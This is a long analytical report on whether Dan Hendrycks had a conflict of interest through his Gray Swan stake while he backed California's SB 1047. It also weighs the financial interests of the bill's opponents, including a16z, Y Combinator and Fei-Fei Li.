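There is less evidence about Hendrycks himself. Gorrell pointed out that soon after Wiener introduced the bill, Hendrycks posted a long thread explaining and defending it. The thread linked to a page, paid for by the Action Fund, that asked people to contact their legislators. Together with the testimony, this shows that Hendrycks knew the bill well and campaigned for it. It does not show which parts he wrote, if any, although it would be surprising if the head of CAIS had no influence on a bill that its lobbying arm was helping to draft.

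The fourth step has a different weakness, since the audit mandate was the Assembly Privacy Committee's own amendment.

### Selling to companies that need an audit

Gorrell called Hendrycks's replies on X "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". He mainly objected that Gray Swan could profit from audits without conducting them. He argued that a firm like PwC would need data to check, which a tool like Shade would have to collect first. Gray Swan could also, he said, sell services that developers would want to include in the safety protocols SB 1047 required.

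Suppose a developer promised in its protocol to test whether a new model could help someone carry out cyberattacks. The developer could pay Gray Swan for a tool to run the tests and record the results, and PwC could later check the records. Gray Swan would have made money from the bill without auditing anyone.

This is a good answer to the comparison with PwC. Hendrycks had explained what the auditors would do, but the critics were concerned about whether the bill would help his company. A business that sells accounting software to companies that need a financial audit can have an interest in the audit rules without being an accounting firm.

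The rejoinder also strengthens the argument by changing the source of the demand. Gorrell originally attributed it to the compulsory audits, but developers would have bought a testing tool mainly to meet the bill's testing requirements, which were there from the beginning and Hendrycks praised at the hearing. The charge therefore does not depend on showing that the Action Fund wanted compulsory audits.

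Gorrell went too far if he was suggesting that an auditor could work only with data from a commercial tool like Shade. Developers could run their own tests, so Gray Swan would have gained only if they preferred to buy its tools or if the bill made them test more than they had planned.

He made two smaller objections to the replies:

- Hendrycks had called himself an adviser, but Gray Swan's website gave his title as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor". The word "adviser" was accurate but left out the more important part, since someone who helped found a company usually owns some of it.
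- He had said that Gray Swan did not intend or plan to offer the required audits, which is not the same as promising that it never would. Gorrell also found it odd that Hendrycks denied being involved in "any such efforts" at the company if it had no plans to make any.

The second objection is fair, but a startup that had launched the day before could hardly have reliably predicted everything it might later sell. Hendrycks's statement was still useful evidence of what the company was planning in July 2024.

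### Power over safety standards

Gorrell also thought regulators and customers might see Gray Swan as an attractive partner because its co-founder had helped draft the rules. If developers then adopted its tools widely, the tools could become the accepted way to judge whether a model was safe. He argued that this would give Gray Swan and Hendrycks "enormous power over the sector" because they would have created both the standards and the means of enforcing them.

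This is partly plausible, because the people who design a popular test influence what others regard as adequate testing, and SB 1047 would have encouraged developers to follow industry best practices. But Hendrycks already had some influence of this kind without Gray Swan or the bill, since AI companies used his benchmarks.

The rest of the charge assumes a lot of success for a new startup. Google, OpenAI and the other large labs would have had to rely on its tools instead of their own, and regulators or courts would have had to accept the results. Even then, the Attorney General would still have been responsible for enforcement.

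In another correction, the article's editors removed Gorrell's claim that the bill would let the Frontier Model Division designate third-party auditors. The correction matters for this charge because a designated company could have become a gatekeeper, especially if the Division had approved few others.

Gorrell may have been working from the June version of the bill, which had the Division accredit auditors. That provision, which best supported his argument about power, had been removed more than two weeks before his article appeared.

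### Gray Swan's statement and the promised divestment

Gray Swan (2024) responded to the article six days later, on 25 July, in a statement on its website. The company said that it took no position on SB 1047, and that employees could share their own views but did not speak for it.

Hendrycks had described Gray Swan's plans on X. In its statement, the company went further and made a commitment: "We are not and will not be an AI compliance auditing company". It also promised not to design products to meet the bill's audit requirements and said that its business model did not depend on the bill. The company aimed to make products for AI developers of every size, whereas SB 1047 would have covered only a few very large ones.

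These promises addressed Gorrell's complaint that Hendrycks had not ruled out audits, but not fully his point about selling to the companies being audited. Gray Swan could keep its promise and still sell Shade to a developer that used it for the tests in its safety protocol. The bill could therefore make Shade more valuable even if Shade was not designed for it.

Gray Swan announced that Hendrycks had decided to divest his "entire financial stake" in the company "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". He would stay on as an adviser without pay or equity.

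By saying this, Gray Swan confirmed that Hendrycks had owned part of the company but did not admit a conflict of interest. People often give up an investment to end an argument about it, and the wording is consistent with Hendrycks believing he had done nothing wrong.

Gray Swan did not disclose the stake's size or value, who would receive it, or when the divestment would be complete. The statement is therefore evidence of a decision to divest, but not of a completed divestment.

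The new arrangement resembled the one Hendrycks had as an adviser to xAI. He told Time magazine that he held no equity in xAI and took a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest. His position at Gray Swan had not met that standard until the July announcement.

### How the story spread

Dean Ball, the policy analyst who had warned that interest groups might capture a new AI regulator, repeated the accusation in August. He had debated the bill with Calvin on The Cognitive Revolution in May, before Gray Swan was publicly known.

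In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, also published by Pirate Wires, Ball wrote that Hendrycks had co-founded a startup that "may well end up providing SB 1047 compliance services". He acknowledged that Hendrycks had since announced plans to divest. Ball thought the episode showed how easily "potential conflicts of interest" could arise when someone worked on academic research, public policy and startups at the same time.

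This charge was milder than Gorrell's, but Ball was more definite about who wrote the bill. He said CAIS and Hendrycks had "drafted the bill in all but name" and called Hendrycks its "intellectual driving force". He referred readers to the earlier Pirate Wires article for the details, so his account should not count as a second source for them.

Ball also argued that Wiener had long been close to effective altruists through their shared interest in building more housing. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to pro-housing groups, including $500,000 to California YIMBY by the time that group sponsored a housing bill of Wiener's that became law in 2021. These ties may help explain why Wiener was willing to listen to CAIS. But the money went to housing campaigns, and it gave neither Wiener nor Hendrycks a financial interest in SB 1047.

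The press still mentioned the accusation when describing Hendrycks after Newsom vetoed the bill. On 13 November, Fortune reported that he had become an adviser to Scale AI, the company with which he had created the weapons evaluation. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, recalled that critics had accused him of a conflict of interest over Gray Swan and that he had promised on X to divest.

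Some details had changed by then. Goldman called Hendrycks an "investor" in Gray Swan and did not mention that he had co-founded it, which understated his connection to the company. She also reported that critics argued the bill would require companies to use auditing tools. SB 1047 would have required audits and safety tests, but not the purchase of a tool like Shade. Her account of the argument makes the link between the bill and Gray Swan's sales seem more direct than Gorrell's article did.

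In a later statement, also included in her article, Hendrycks joked that Scale AI would pay him 12 times as much as xAI, "namely $12 a year instead of $1", and said that he had no equity in the company, "as with other advisory roles". If he was still advising Gray Swan in November, this implies that he no longer owned any of it.

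## Did the Gray Swan stake amount to a conflict of interest?

By the usual definition, Hendrycks had a conflict of interest while he owned part of Gray Swan and campaigned for SB 1047. He did not disclose the stake when he testified for the bill on 2 July 2024. Gray Swan announced 23 days later that he would give it up. There is no good evidence that the stake changed his advice or the bill's text.

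### What counts as a conflict of interest

Much of the careful work on conflicts of interest comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers often have ties to drug companies. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson gave an influential definition that distinguishes a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare, from a secondary interest, such as money, that tends to unduly influence a professional's judgment.

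The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which draws on Thompson's work, defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict when she chooses between its drug and a competitor's, even if she always picks the better drug. If the shares do distort her choice, she has committed a separate, worse offense, possibly malpractice.

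The National Academies argue that outsiders usually cannot find out what someone's motives were and often cannot judge the decision until the damage is done. They therefore think that the common reply to a conflict-of-interest charge, "I would never let money affect my decisions," does not address the problem.

Gray Swan said that Hendrycks was giving up his shares to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict. The National Academies advise against this common phrase because it suggests that a conflict is only apparent until someone misbehaves. They also warn that a loose idea of appearances lets people make accusations based on ignorance or prejudice. The test is whether someone who knew the facts would see a real risk.

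Another danger is calling every strong opinion a conflict of interest. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, suggest rules of thumb for identifying conflicts in research. A person can in principle get rid of a conflict, for example by selling shares, but not their training or experience. A conflict also pushes judgment in a predictable direction, and its effects may spread well beyond one person.

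Hendrycks's shares fit this description because he could sell them and they gave him a reason to favor rules that would increase demand for safety testing. His belief that AI could cause a catastrophe also gave him a reason to favor those rules, but it does not fit the description.

### Did others rely on his judgment?

One could argue that Hendrycks was just an advocate, so he had no duty of impartiality that money could compromise. Legislators expect a bill's sponsors to argue for it. Laura Bennett, who represented the California Chamber of Commerce when she spoke against SB 1047 at the July hearing, was clearly an advocate too.

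Hendrycks appeared before the Assembly Judiciary Committee as a scientist and the head of a nonprofit. According to CalMatters' transcript, he said that the companies had already committed to the testing several times and that he did not think the bill's supporters were "pushing for anything too unreasonable". Few legislators could check a technical judgment like that, and someone who owns part of a company that sells testing tools has a financial reason to find testing requirements reasonable.

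CAIS also relied on Hendrycks to put its mission ahead of his own business. A private interest could therefore matter in his role, though less than it would for a legislator who votes on a bill or an official who enforces it.

### Could the bill have raised the value of his shares?

Gray Swan's promise not to conduct compliance audits ruled out only one way of profiting from SB 1047. Every version of the bill required developers to assess dangerous models, and developers could have bought Gray Swan's tools to help.

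It was far from certain that Gray Swan would gain from the bill. The bill would have covered only a few developers, which could have tested their own models, and most had already promised to do so.

Still, a bill that adds little to an industry's sales can be worth a lot to the owner of one startup. As an invented example, suppose SB 1047 had brought Gray Swan an extra $1 million a year in sales, investors valued the company at ten times its annual sales, and Hendrycks owned 10 percent. His shares would have gained $1 million in value.

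The National Academies single out shares in small biotechnology companies because the result of one clinical trial can make them very valuable or worthless. SB 1047 was much less important to Gray Swan than a trial is to such a company, but it could plausibly have affected the value of Hendrycks's shares.

### Did he influence the relevant rules?

Hendrycks's organization played a substantial part in drafting the bill, and Goldman credits him personally with "a big role". The strongest evidence for the charge comes from versions of the bill that predate the Assembly Privacy Committee's hearing on 18 June. They required safety testing and provided for a state scheme to accredit outside auditors. The 5 June text also mentioned modifications by "third-party experts", wording that might have required developers to pay outside testers.

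It is difficult to tell whether Hendrycks's stake influenced these provisions. Almost any law on catastrophic AI risk would require some testing, and the accreditation scheme was optional. The reference to outside experts would have helped a company like Gray Swan most, but it was removed on 18 June, before anyone had publicly raised the issue of his shares.

The committee made outside audits compulsory on the same day. In 2025, a year later, it amended SB 53 to require annual audits, in line with the recommendations of Newsom's working group, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The audit requirement had a later start date to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. Hendrycks had announced his divestment long before these amendments, so the committee's interest in audits did not depend on his shares.

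This weakens the accusation that he used SB 1047 to create a market for his company, but it does not rule out a conflict of interest, which requires only a risk of undue influence.

### What he told the committee

Nobody mentioned Gray Swan while the committee discussed SB 1047 in July. The rules did not require Hendrycks to disclose his stake, but disclosing it would have taken only one sentence. Ari Kagan, who spoke briefly in support of the bill, introduced himself as both the founder of a startup called Momentum and a representative of Economic Security California.

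Gray Swan had not yet launched, so Hendrycks may have wanted to keep its name secret. He could still have said that he had co-founded an AI security company, or let someone else from his organization testify. He may have told Wiener or CAIS's board privately, which would have been better than telling nobody but would not have helped committee members weighing his testimony.

Hendrycks did not mention his advisory role at xAI either. When he explained why voluntary commitments were unreliable, he criticized Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all competitors of xAI. This omission was less serious because the role was already public. Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024), published four weeks before the hearing, described him as both xAI's safety adviser and one of the bill's main backers. Legislators could have looked this up, but they had no easy way to find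 out about a company still in stealth mode.

Gray Swan named Dan Hendrycks as a co-founder on its website when the company launched, so he was not trying to hide the connection indefinitely. But by then the bill had passed the Senate and two Assembly committees.

Disclosure would not have removed the conflict. Bero and Grundy call disclosure "only a first step" and worry that people who disclose an interest may feel free to do nothing more about it. Hendrycks gave up his interest shortly after it became public, but he had failed to disclose it when legislators could have used the information.

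### How serious was the conflict?

The National Academies judge the severity of a conflict of interest by how likely the private interest is to have undue influence and how much harm could result. The table applies their criteria to Hendrycks's position in early July 2024.

| Criterion | Hendrycks's position |
|---|---|
| Value of the private interest | Never published; shares in a new startup can become very valuable or worthless |
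| Closeness of the relationship | Close, since he was a co-founder and adviser |
| Freedom to make decisions | Limited; he could advise on the bill, but Wiener and the legislature decided |
| Importance of the role's purpose | High, since the bill concerned mass casualties and other catastrophes |
| Reach of the consequences | Wide, since the bill would have affected the leading AI developers |
| Accountability | Good for the bill's text, which opponents could examine; poor for the stake until Gray Swan launched |

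The conflict was moderate at most. Hendrycks was making proposals in a public process, and well-funded opponents had every reason to look for provisions that served private interests. A regulator who held the same shares and secretly decided which testing tools companies could use would have had a much worse conflict.

His earlier record also makes it unlikely that the shares explain his support for the bill. According to Time's 2023 profile, he founded CAIS after finishing his doctorate. He told the magazine that a military arms race in AI would have an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity. Someone who believed that would have supported a law like SB 1047 even without owning shares, and might also have started a company to make AI safer.

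The shares could still have had some effect. A sincere supporter could be a little too ready to believe that more testing is worth its cost, or to overlook cheaper alternatives. Better evidence of bias would be a provision that Hendrycks supported even though it favored Gray Swan and went against his organization's stated goals, but nobody has identified one.

Some people might see Hendrycks's convictions as a bigger source of bias than his shares. Bero and Grundy describe a 2005 Scottish case in which a smoker's unpaid expert witnesses faced well-paid experts for Imperial Tobacco. The judge thought the unpaid experts were more biased because they had dedicated their careers to the subject. Bero and Grundy reject this reasoning because there is strong evidence that industry money distorts research, while personal convictions can lead researchers in different directions. By their standard,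 critics could reasonably challenge Hendrycks's beliefs about AI, but only the shares gave him a conflict of interest.

### What California law required

California's main ethics law, the Political Reform Act of 1974, bars public officials from taking part in government decisions if they know or should know that they have a financial interest in them. It also requires many officials to file public statements of their investments and income. Hendrycks ran a private nonprofit, so advising a senator and testifying at a hearing would not have made him a public official under these rules.

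The Act regulates lobbyists differently, requiring them to register with the state and their employers to report how much they spend on lobbying and which bills they try to influence. The public can see who is paying for the lobbying, but lobbyists don't have to list their own shares, so the reports would not have revealed Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan even if he had been a registered lobbyist.

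Registered lobbyists also may not deceive legislators about facts relevant to a bill. Whether someone counts as a lobbyist depends largely on how much they earn from communicating with officials, or on whether doing so is one of their main duties. Someone who runs a research nonprofit and occasionally testifies would probably not qualify. Even if they did, it would be hard to treat silence on a question nobody asked as deception.

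Larger charities must state on their annual return whether they have a written conflict-of-interest policy, but federal tax law does not require them to have one. Hendrycks and the organizations he worked with were therefore mostly free to decide whether to disclose the stake to legislators.

### Would SB 1047's own rule have covered him?

The California Legislature set a stricter rule for the Board of Frontier Models. Members could not have any financial stake in the entities the board regulated, either when appointed or while serving.

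An audit firm would probably have counted as an entity regulated by the board. The board would have approved the Government Operations Agency's binding rules for audits, and the Attorney General could have sought penalties against auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke them. A lawyer for an auditor's shareholder might have argued that the agency wrote the rules and the board only approved them. This argument would probably have failed, because it implies that the board regulated nobody, which would have made the ban meaningless, and the Legislature instructed courts to interpret the bill liberally to achieve its purposes.

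A company that only sold testing tools is a harder case. The bill imposed duties on developers, auditors and operators of large computing clusters, but not on companies like Gray Swan that sold products to developers. Someone who owned shares in Gray Swan might therefore have qualified for the board's seat for an expert in AI safety. That person would then have voted on yearly guidance about how developers should prevent catastrophic risks, and the guidance could have recommended the kind of tests Gray Swan sold.

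Two broader rules might have closed this gap. Members had to be free of outside influence, and they could not have an occupation, "whether gainful or not", that was incompatible with their duties. The second rule could have covered unpaid advisers as well as shareholders. But the specific ban on financial interests was better suited to excluding people with shares in AI developers than those with shares in the developers' suppliers.

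### The $20 million figure

After the veto, some supporters of the bill greatly overstated what Hendrycks gave up by divesting. The writer Scott Alexander reported in a post on Astral Codex Ten that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million of equity in an AI company after "trolls" accused him of a conflict of interest. Alexander supported the bill and based much of the post on anonymous sources who also supported it.

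He later corrected this in a footnote. The Gray Swan stake "wasn't worth anywhere near that amount", and the $20 million was xAI equity that Hendrycks said he had turned down. The original sentence had combined Hendrycks's decision to give up his Gray Swan shares with his decision to refuse shares in xAI.

Hendrycks's decision about xAI equity probably had nothing to do with the accusations over SB 1047. He already held none in 2023, when he told Time that this was to avoid conflicts of interest. The $20 million figure comes from him, and its basis is not public.

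If the figure is accurate, his refusal suggests that he wasn't mainly interested in making money from AI, because someone who was would have had little reason to turn down such a large sum. The refusal also makes his stake in Gray Swan harder to excuse as an oversight. By 2023 he understood why someone advising the public on AI safety might avoid owning shares in an AI company, but he didn't apply the same rule to a company he had helped to found. Founders usually receive shares, which may explain the difference but doesn't remove the conflict.

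Nobody has published the value of the Gray Swan stake. Alexander described the divestment as already done, and Hendrycks said in November 2024 that he had no equity from his advisory roles. These statements suggest that Hendrycks gave up the shares, although both came from him or his allies.

It is also unclear whether he sold his shares, gave them away or returned them to the company. If he sold them after the launch, he may have made some money, but he would not have gained from anything that happened to the bill after the sale.

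When Gray Swan announced the divestment, the Assembly Appropriations Committee and both houses still had to vote on the bill. The amendment that brought the first compulsory audits forward by two years came later, in August. If the divestment was complete by then, Hendrycks had no shares that could benefit from the change.

### The ties that remained

Hendrycks stayed on as an unpaid adviser, and Gray Swan looked forward to his "continued contributions to our products and services". He could still have wanted the company to do well because he had helped create it and liked the people who ran it. Bero and Grundy accept that personal relationships can create conflicts, but say their effects rarely extend beyond the immediate situation.

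This remaining tie was much weaker than ownership. He would not have earned money if SB 1047 had increased the company's sales, and everyone could now take the connection into account. But Gray Swan did not promise that he would never receive shares again, so the conflict could have returned if the arrangement changed.

Hendrycks was advising xAI, which the bill would probably have regulated. He was still the company's safety adviser in April 2025, with a salary of $1 and no equity, according to a profile for the Singapore Conference on AI. He therefore had almost nothing to gain financially from xAI's success, but he might have wanted to stay on good terms with Musk or keep his influence over the company's safety work.

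It is hard to say how this would have affected Hendrycks's views on SB 1047. The bill would have imposed costs on xAI as well as its competitors, so loyalty to the company could have been a reason to oppose it. Alexander guessed that Hendrycks had instead influenced Musk, and deserved much of the credit for Musk's support of the bill.

The bill reflected the fact that unpaid advisers can be important insiders. Its whistleblower protections would have treated them as employees if they helped a developer assess the risk of critical harm. That would probably have included Hendrycks at xAI.

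His formal role at Scale AI began after the veto, so it could not have given him a conflict while legislators were considering the bill. He had already worked with the company on research, including an evaluation he mentioned at the hearing. Such work can create loyalties too, but he disclosed it to the committee, and there is no sign that he stood to make money from it.

Critics in Pirate Wires also pointed to the roughly $10 million that CAIS had received from Open Philanthropy. A nonprofit that depends on one donor has a reason to keep that donor happy, and the National Academies regard long-term funding as more likely to influence an organization than a single grant. But the Academies are generally less concerned about payments to an institution than about payments that increase someone's personal income.

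The grants also supported CAIS's mission. A conflict of interest requires a second interest that could lead a person to act against their duty, and a donor who wants less risk from AI does not obviously provide one. Critics would have a stronger argument if they could show that the donor had invested in companies that would profit from SB 1047 and had pressed CAIS to support it for that reason.

### Gray Swan's business after the veto

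Gray Swan claimed in July 2024 that its business did not depend on SB 1047, and the veto made it possible to check this. The company survived and found work with the leading AI labs. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, for example, it published results from a test that Gray Swan had developed and run. The test measured how well models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

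This record supports Gray Swan's claim that it could do business without the bill. AI companies want to know whether attackers can manipulate their products, whatever the law requires. But we cannot tell from the record how much more Gray Swan would have earned if Newsom had signed SB 1047. Since January 2026, SB 53, which he did sign, has also given the largest developers some legal reasons to test their models.

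Work of this kind could also give Gray Swan some of the influence over safety standards that Gorrell feared, even though no law requires developers to use its tests. When Ion Stoica opposed SB 1047 at the July hearing, he similarly wanted researchers to publish credible tests, which he expected developers to use voluntarily.

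## What financial interests did the bill's opponents have?

Supporters of SB 1047 responded to the accusation against Hendrycks by saying that the bill's loudest opponents had far more money at stake than he did. In *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, an article for The Nation, Lovely (2024) argued that "AI's capitalists" were defending "their perceived material interests" against civil society groups, workers and the public. He mainly criticized a16z.

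Lovely was right that the opponents had larger financial interests. This doesn't clear Hendrycks, because his accusers' motives have no bearing on whether he had a conflict of interest. But the opponents' interests do matter when judging what they said about the bill.

### Andreessen Horowitz's investments

The best evidence of Andreessen Horowitz's financial interests is its letter to Wiener of 2 August 2024. The firm told him it had more than $35 billion in committed capital, the money that investors have promised to its funds. Those funds held investments in nearly 100 companies that develop AI, several of which had raised well over $100 million to pay for training models.

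Lovely adds that a16z had invested in OpenAI and Facebook, and that its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on the board of Facebook's parent company, Meta. He thought this undermined the firm's claim to speak for "little tech". The investments also complicate the firm's argument that SB 1047 would entrench the largest labs, because a bill that protected OpenAI from competitors would have raised the value of a16z's shares in OpenAI while lowering the value of its shares in those competitors. More simply, the firm had reason to oppose the bill because it would have imposed costs on OpenAI, Meta and any startup in a16z's funds that grew large enough to train a covered model.

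The letter suggests that this last group could be large, claiming that even early-stage AI startups have training costs that "routinely exceed" $100 million. But its evidence is the amount that startups had raised, and a company that raises $150 million also spends it on salaries, data and more than one model. Few such companies would have spent $100 million on computing power for a single model, which was the bill's threshold.

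Suppose, using invented figures, that a16z's AI investments were worth $5 billion and SB 1047 would have reduced their value by 1 percent. The funds would have lost $50 million. Partners in venture firms typically keep about a fifth of the profits, so their share of the loss would have been about $10 million. By comparison, Hendrycks's shares in Gray Swan gained $1 million from the bill in the earlier invented example. Even if a16z expected the bill to have only a slight effect, the firm had good financial reasons to fight it.

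Other investors were in a similar position. Bloomberg Law reported that Bay Area AI startups raised more than $27 billion in 2023, over half of the world's venture funding for AI startups.

The firm was open about its interest. In December 2024, after the veto, Martin Casado of a16z told a Fortune conference, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (Brice, 2024) reports that he thought investors should have a voice in such debates but not lead them, and that he admitted he had led this one.

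### Lobbying against the bill

Like OpenAI and Y Combinator, a16z had registered lobbyists working on SB 1047. *Lies and deception*, an article Lovely co-wrote, reports that the firm hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and encouraged senior politicians to criticize the bill. In the June interview on a16z's website, Midha urged listeners to call their Assembly members and ask them to vote no.

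The venture capital firm a16z hired an adviser close to Governor Newsom, which is a common way to get access to a governor. The hire shows how much a16z cared about the outcome, but it doesn't show that the adviser changed Newsom's mind, since he had many other reasons to veto the bill.

Spending on the campaign against SB 1047 is hard to measure because California requires companies that employ lobbyists to report their total lobbying spending and the bills they worked on, but not how much they spent on each bill. Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July to September 2024, its highest quarterly figure in the state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). The legislature passed SB 1047 that quarter, but Google was also fighting AB 886, a bill to make technology platforms pay news publishers.

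Some companies influenced the wider debate in ways that were harder to trace. In July 2024, Shakeel Hashim, who writes the newsletter Transformer, reported that the American Edge Project had spent more than $150,000 on Facebook ads that raised fears about China and urged people to oppose "anti-innovation" laws. Meta funded the group, but the group's name did not reveal this.

### Y Combinator's letter

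Y Combinator published its letter against SB 1047 in June 2024. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that more than 140 companies signed it. They objected to developers' liability for misuse, the computing threshold, the shutdown requirement and what they saw as vague language.

Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, called the startup incubator's letter against the bill a "grassroots letter" that had come from its community of founders in less than 48 hours. But Y Combinator owns part of the startups it backs, so it had a direct interest in their success. About half of those companies were working on AI in 2024, according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), a Politico newsletter.

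The founders may well have believed what they signed. Most ran companies far too small for the bill to cover, so they had little reason to fear its requirements. They had more reason to worry that Meta and others would stop releasing the open models many startups relied on. Protecting a cheap supply of models is a commercial interest, but legislators can legitimately consider it.

The letter's most alarming claim was that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener (2024) called this "categorically false" in a 1 July reply to both firms, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. CalMatters traces the claim to the bill's perjury provisions, but perjury requires knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake about a model's risks would not have qualified.

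Wiener also wrote that Y Combinator was among the first organizations he consulted in 2023, and that he was still waiting for its detailed suggestions. Y Combinator would probably have sent some if it had only wanted a better bill, but it might have sent none because it thought the whole approach was wrong, regardless of its investments.

### Fei-Fei Li and World Labs

Among the bill's opponents, the closest parallel to Hendrycks is Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. On 6 August 2024, Fortune published an opinion article by Li (2024) opposing the bill, under a headline that called her the "Godmother of AI". She argued that SB 1047 would hurt universities, open-source developers and "little tech". Neither the article nor its author note mentioned that she had co-founded World Labs, an AI startup backed by a16z.

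The connection was already public. Reuters had reported it three months earlier in *Exclusive-Stanford AI leader Fei-Fei Li building 'spatial intelligence' startup* (2024), and so had Fortune itself in Goldman's newsletter *The ‘godmother’ of AI is getting into the startup game* (2024).

| Date (2024) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 May | Reuters reports, from unnamed sources, that a16z has invested in Li's startup |
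| 6 May | Fortune's newsletter repeats the report |
| 17 July | The Financial Times reports that investors value World Labs at more than $1 billion |
| 6 August | Fortune publishes Li's article against SB 1047 |
| 15 August | Eight members of Congress ask Newsom to veto the bill; Lovely points out the missing disclosure |
| 16 August | Nancy Pelosi opposes the bill |
| 13 September | World Labs announces $230 million in funding |
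| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill and names Li to lead work on new guardrails |

The July valuation comes from SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li reportedly raises $100M for new spatial intelligence startup* (2024), which summarizes the Financial Times report. Eulerpool's *Stanford Professor Fei-Fei Li Founds Billion-Dollar Startup* (2024) reports that Li did not respond to requests for comment about the startup at that time and that a16z declined to comment. Those requests came before her article, so her silence is not evidence of how she would answer the criticism over disclosure. In September the company confirmed that a16z was one of three firms that jointly led its funding, according to Reuters' *'AI godmother' Fei-Fei Li raises $230 million to launch AI startup* (2024).

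The omission mattered because politicians relied on Li's authority. After the veto, Lovely wrote in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that the letter from Congress and Pelosi's statement both prominently cited Li's article. Pelosi described Li as "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher". Neither the letter nor the statement mentioned World Labs or a16z. Lovely also wrote that the connection appeared nowhere in Fortune. It was absent from Li's article, but the magazine's newsletter mentioned it in May.

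Others presented her the same way. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted the article the next day in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*, which mentioned only her Stanford posts. On 26 August, Fortune (2024) described her as a Stanford scientist and former Google researcher.

Fortune had disclosed the interests of the bill's supporters more carefully. In July, Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that Hendrycks advised xAI and that Open Philanthropy funded his nonprofit. The article called Li a Stanford professor but did not mention her startup, which Goldman had covered in May.

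Li had a potential conflict of interest because readers and legislators relied on her as an independent academic while she had a large financial interest in an AI company. If investors valued World Labs at $1 billion, each 1 percent of the company was worth $10 million on paper. But the bill was not closely linked to her company's profits. It covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and World Labs had raised only about that much by July, so it could hardly have spent it all on one model. Even with the $230 million announced in September, one such model would have used more than two-fifths of its funding.

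The bill could still have affected World Labs indirectly, by making open models scarcer or AI investors more cautious. Li may also have wanted to stay on good terms with a16z, which was campaigning against the bill. Hendrycks had a stronger reason for bias, since SB 1047 might have brought customers to Gray Swan, but Li's company seems to have been much more valuable than his.

Li's record makes it unlikely that a16z's money explains her position. She had been asking President Biden to fund computing power for universities, and she defends the same cause in her article. She later co-wrote the working group report that led to SB 53 and signed a joint statement when it became law, according to California Compute, an unofficial website. Someone simply protecting her investors from regulation would probably not have done that.

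Li's article contained mistakes. She wrote that the bill covered models that used a certain amount of computing power "or" cost $100 million, but a new model had to meet both conditions. She also warned that a "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community", although the June amendments had limited the shutdown duty for modified models to copies that the developer controlled. In an open letter to her, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed her reading of the bill and complained that she offered little in its place, but he did not mention her investors.

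Li and Hendrycks could easily have disclosed their interests. *California's Effort to Regulate AI Would Stifle Innovation*, Wagner's attack on the bill in The Information, carried a note below her name identifying her as the founder of a venture firm. Fortune could have added a similar line about World Labs to Li's piece, and Li could have asked for one. Hendrycks could have mentioned his company, Gray Swan, to the Assembly committee. Li's omission was less serious than his because anyone who searched for her name could have found her connection to World Labs, while Gray Swan was still secret when Hendrycks testified.

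### Politicians, publishers and policy institutes

Lovely extended his charge to Zoe Lofgren, one of the eight members of Congress who wrote to Newsom. He reported that she had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars in donations from large technology companies and venture capital, and that her daughter worked on Google's legal team. Her district includes much of Silicon Valley, so she would have heard the industry's views even if she had received no donations.

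People also speculated about why Pelosi opposed the bill, though the facts they cited don't establish her motive. Astral Codex Ten offered what it called the boring explanation, that she represents San Francisco and has many friends and donors who invest in technology. Fortune mentioned a political motive, that Wiener wanted her seat in Congress and might one day run against her daughter for it.

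Mike Solana, the founder of Pirate Wires, which published the accusation against Hendrycks, also worked for Founders Fund, a venture firm that invests in AI companies. Pirate Wires (2024) later covered a16z's letter to Wiener as part of a wave of opposition. Solana's job gave readers good reason to check the article about Hendrycks, but its central fact was correct. Hendrycks did own part of Gray Swan, and the company confirmed it within a week.

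Several free-market institutes opposed SB 1047 too. The R Street Institute and the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) posted a coalition letter on their websites. In August, R Street and TechFreedom, another policy group, joined technology trade groups in a letter asking Newsom to veto the bill, according to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024).

An institute that signed a letter with a trade group agreed with its position, but the signature doesn't show that the institute was paid. To show that money influenced an institute, a critic would need to know who funded it in 2024 and whether it changed its position to suit those funders. Groups that oppose most regulation would probably have opposed this bill anyway. The same caution applies to the AI safety organizations that supported the bill.

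### Did a16z misdescribe the bill?

Midha claimed in June that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for any of the hazardous capabilities the bill defined, which he called an impossible standard. *Lies and deception* points out that the bill required only "reasonable assurance", which it said did "not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

By August a16z knew about this wording, because its letter to Wiener quotes it. In the letter, a16z made a better argument, that the bill explained only what reasonable assurance was not, never what it was. Yet a16z left the June interview on its website with the original claim unchanged.

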